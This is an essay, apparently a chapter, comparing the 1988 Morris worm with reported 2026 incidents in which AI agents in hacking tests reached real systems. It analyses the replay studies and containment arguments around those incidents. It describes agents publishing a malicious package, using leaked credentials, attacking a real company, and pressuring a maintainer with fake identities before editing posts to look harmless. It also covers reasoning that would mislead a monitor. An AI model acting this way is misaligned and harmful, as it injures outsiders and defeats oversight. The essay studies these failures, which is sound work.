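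In his 2024 talk *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, Scott Aaronson said that whether AI will outperform people at everything, take over from us or threaten our existence is logically distinct from whether it will ever truly think. When someone wrote on his blog that GPT only seems to interpret sentences and learn, he replied that it would then only seem to change civilisation. The distinction isn't by itself a reason for alarm. Aaronson takes seriously the possibility that AI will far surpass us without ever threatening us, either because such systems wouldn't tend to or because people will have learned to prevent it.

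### The Morris worm

A program needs little intelligence to be dangerous. On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from one computer to another over the internet. It was a few thousand lines long and didn't delete anything, but each copy used some of a computer's processing power, and machines with many copies became too slow to use. By the usual estimate, it infected about 6,000 computers, or a tenth of the internet at the time, though that figure began as a guess.

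Morris had tried to prevent the overload. When a new copy reached a computer, it checked whether another copy was already there, and if so, it usually shut down. An administrator could have kept the worm out by faking a positive answer, so Morris made one copy in seven stay anyway. He underestimated how often copies would arrive. If 70 reached the same machine in a night, about ten would stay, and each would try to spread to other machines.

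Morris knew every step of the program because he had written it, but he didn't foresee how it would behave on thousands of connected machines. He and a friend sent an anonymous message explaining how to stop the worm, but the network was so congested that the message arrived too late to help. Within days, programmers at Berkeley and MIT had worked out how the worm operated. Administrators learned from this analysis which weaknesses to fix, but each machine stayed vulnerable until it was fixed.

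The worm's simplicity did limit the danger in one respect. It could get into a computer only by the few methods Morris had given it, and once administrators blocked those, it couldn't look for others.

### What the agents did in 2026

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and run in a loop, so that its outputs become actions. In 2026 several developers found that agents had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases involving its Claude models. In each exercise, the agent had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. Anthropic told the agents that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access.

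In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository from which people install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the repository removed it within an hour. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security firms that test new packages in isolation. But one firm's system leaked its login details, and the agent used them to get into that firm's live database.

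In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target of an exercise, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. An unreleased research model lost its target when the exercise shut the machine down after 24 hours. It then broke into unrelated systems nearby on the network, and stopped only after it recognised the name of a real company. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task. These events were rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from other kinds of test, and found no other case as severe.

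The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, discovered a separate incident on 28 July. It had deliberately given agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

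These incidents are evidence against Andreessen's assurance that people control AI. AISI's staff stopped the agents within about an hour of noticing the problem, but the unauthorised actions had begun three days earlier. During those three days the staff, like the owner of Wiener's bottle factory, did not know there was anything to stop.

### What the replays found

Researchers at both organisations later reran the models from points partway through the original transcripts. They used another AI model to simulate the responses, so nothing reached the real internet. By changing the information a model was given, they could see what affected its actions.

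Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that the internet it had reached was simulated. In July Anthropic largely accepted this and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims about what the model believed based only on what the model said. One reason was an experiment in which separate copies of Mythos 5 judged each piece of evidence from the incident in isolation and thought that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly treated new evidence as a sign that the internet was real in only about 1% of its actions.

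Anthropic then replayed the moment just before the model committed to publishing the package. Adding signs that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays either way. Only when it was told outright that the machine was on the public internet did it avoid its original route in every replay, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to publish the package instead.

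Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, did a similar experiment on the AISI incident. They replayed it from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, and added up to 16 clarifications to the model's summary of its work so far, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With about four clarifications, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 replays. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25.

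Five of the six other models in this comparison also often continued when their answers to direct questions implied that they shouldn't. The size of this mismatch between answers and actions depended on how the questions were worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear mismatch in just three models, including Mythos 5.

### Which description would have predicted the attacks

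As with Samuel's checkers program, people can predict what a model is likely to do by running a copy on the same input. Anthropic did roughly this when it replayed the AISI incident. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0–13% for three other models. But nobody had that transcript before the exercise, because it included responses from real websites and people. The description "it predicts the next token" fits all four models equally well, so nobody could have used it to predict which was most likely to attack.

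Describing the agent in terms of its task gives better predictions. If an agent is trying to get the flag and can't find a permitted way, we should expect it to try others, including ones its operators didn't intend. AISI explained the attacks this way. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, though agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. In Anthropic's case, Mythos 5 had decided to publish its package by its 70th action. It succeeded about 1,300 actions later, having spent most of them getting around obstacles. Researchers look for this kind of persistence when they test for goal-directedness.

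Neither organisation predicted the attacks, even though both routinely describe models as pursuing tasks. AISI hadn't told the agents not to deceive people, because it hadn't been clear that models trained to behave well needed such an instruction. It had, in effect, taken the intentional stance but attributed the wrong priorities to the agents. Asking Mythos 5 about its plans could have made this mistake worse, because its answers often suggested that it would stop.

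Capable models answered separate questions consistently in Smolin and Wilder's study, but in the replays, a model's answers to questions were a poor guide to what it did during a long task. The model may have known an attack was harmful but given the harm little weight, or its training may have shaped its answers better than its conduct over hundreds of steps. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest the second explanation, but they couldn't test it without details of the training.

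They also think that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning". They listed 15 types of bad argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, all of which supported the conclusion that he was simulated. In 12% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited dates in 2026 as a sign of a simulation, although Anthropic had released it in June 2026. Whether or not the model has real motives, its stated reasons tend to favour whatever lets the task continue, so an overseer should give them less weight. One of Anthropic's automated monitors would have missed the Python incident because it reads models' reasoning, and this reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

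Describing the agents as only trying to get the flag also leads to some wrong predictions. An agent with no other goal would never give up, but the unreleased research model did when Anthropic told it that it could end a broken exercise without penalty. It ended the exercise in every such replay, within four turns of finding that its target was gone. That description also can't by itself explain why most runs passed without incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 runs, and the model presumably had the same goal in the other 34.

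### Facts about a mechanism that bear on danger

Some people see these incidents mainly as failures by the people running the tests. Semafor's *Anthropic, OpenAI models attempt to fool humans* points out that AISI was testing the agents on attacking computers, so the agents were doing what it had asked. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos says he described an earlier breach, in which an OpenAI agent got into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, as more of a containment story than an attacker story. RTTNews' *AI Safety Debate Intensifies After OpenAI Model Breached Hugging Face Systems* (2026) reports that some researchers wanted better containment after that breach, while others thought that developers must train models not to pursue unintended goals.

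In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and argue that its risks depend largely on how people use it and how much power they give it. They recommend familiar safeguards such as monitoring, fail-safes and giving a system no more access than it needs. They also doubt that organisations would let an AI make important decisions before it had proved reliable in less important ones.

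Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. It also found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. A description of the mechanism is therefore much more informative for judging danger if it includes what the model is connected to as well as its matrices.

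But the agents did this damage during tests, which are supposed to show whether a model is reliable before anyone depends on it. Narayanan and Kapoor's safeguard of proving a system in less important settings works only if those settings are properly closed off. Deployment also can't explain why models behaved differently in the same setting. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises, running each exercise several times, and recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise:

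| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason in its reasoning when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
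| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

All eight are language models and had the same kinds of tools, so most of the difference presumably comes from how their developers trained them. The reasons in the last column affect how reassuring a low figure is. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but mostly because of practical obstacles that a more capable model might get past. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside its task. But the newer Claude models suspected much more often than Mythos 5 that someone was testing their alignment, meaning whether they reliably act as people intend, and they may behave worse when they don't suspect a test. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs it correctly stated that the results it was getting were fabricated.

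Memory is also part of the mechanism. Anthropic replayed the Python incident with an added message reminding Mythos 5 to leave alone any system that its task didn't name. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since. An engineer who knows this can repeat the instruction before every risky action, but she wouldn't have learned to do that from knowing only that the model was trying to get the flag.

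Wiping an agent's memory between runs may not isolate the runs from each other. In the AISI incident, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing accounts it had set up. Agents in later runs found and used them. Whether a system can remember therefore depends both on what its developers store and on where it can write.

Being able to stop an agent can limit harm even when nobody predicted it. Anthropic's runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, which left plenty of time to intervene. AISI's security team caught its incident through general monitoring of network traffic, and nobody was using a system designed to monitor the exercise in real time. AISI has since said that it is introducing one that can block actions as they happen. Letting the agent give up can also help, as it did with the research model that quit when it was allowed to.

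### Tool, accident and goal pursuit

A machine can cause harm in at least three ways, and each needs a different remedy. If a thief uses an agent to break into a bank's computers, the agent is a tool, and keeping it away from the thief makes the bank safer. If faulty code makes a trading program buy the wrong shares, as at Knight Capital, the harm is an accident, and the firm can prevent a repeat by correcting the code. The third way is harm by goal pursuit, in which a goal-directed system hurts people through what it does to reach an outcome. Blocking one route to that outcome may not help much, because the system may find another.

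Real cases often combine these. Morris used his worm as a tool when he deliberately sent it into other people's computers, but the overload was an accident. In 2026 the testers had asked for an attack, though on a different target, and misconfigurations helped the agents reach real targets. Opus 4.7's attack was the closest to an accident. The model recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise included it, and in replays it attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised.

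Goal pursuit explains Mythos 5's attacks better, whether or not the model wants anything in Andreessen's sense. Closing the internet connection would have prevented its 2026 attacks. But when Anthropic later built exercises that a model could complete only by acting against outsiders or leaving the environment it was confined to, Mythos 5 did so more readily than any other model tested. Engineers who run it in a new setting should therefore expect it to look for gaps they have missed, a risk that the 1988 worm did not pose.
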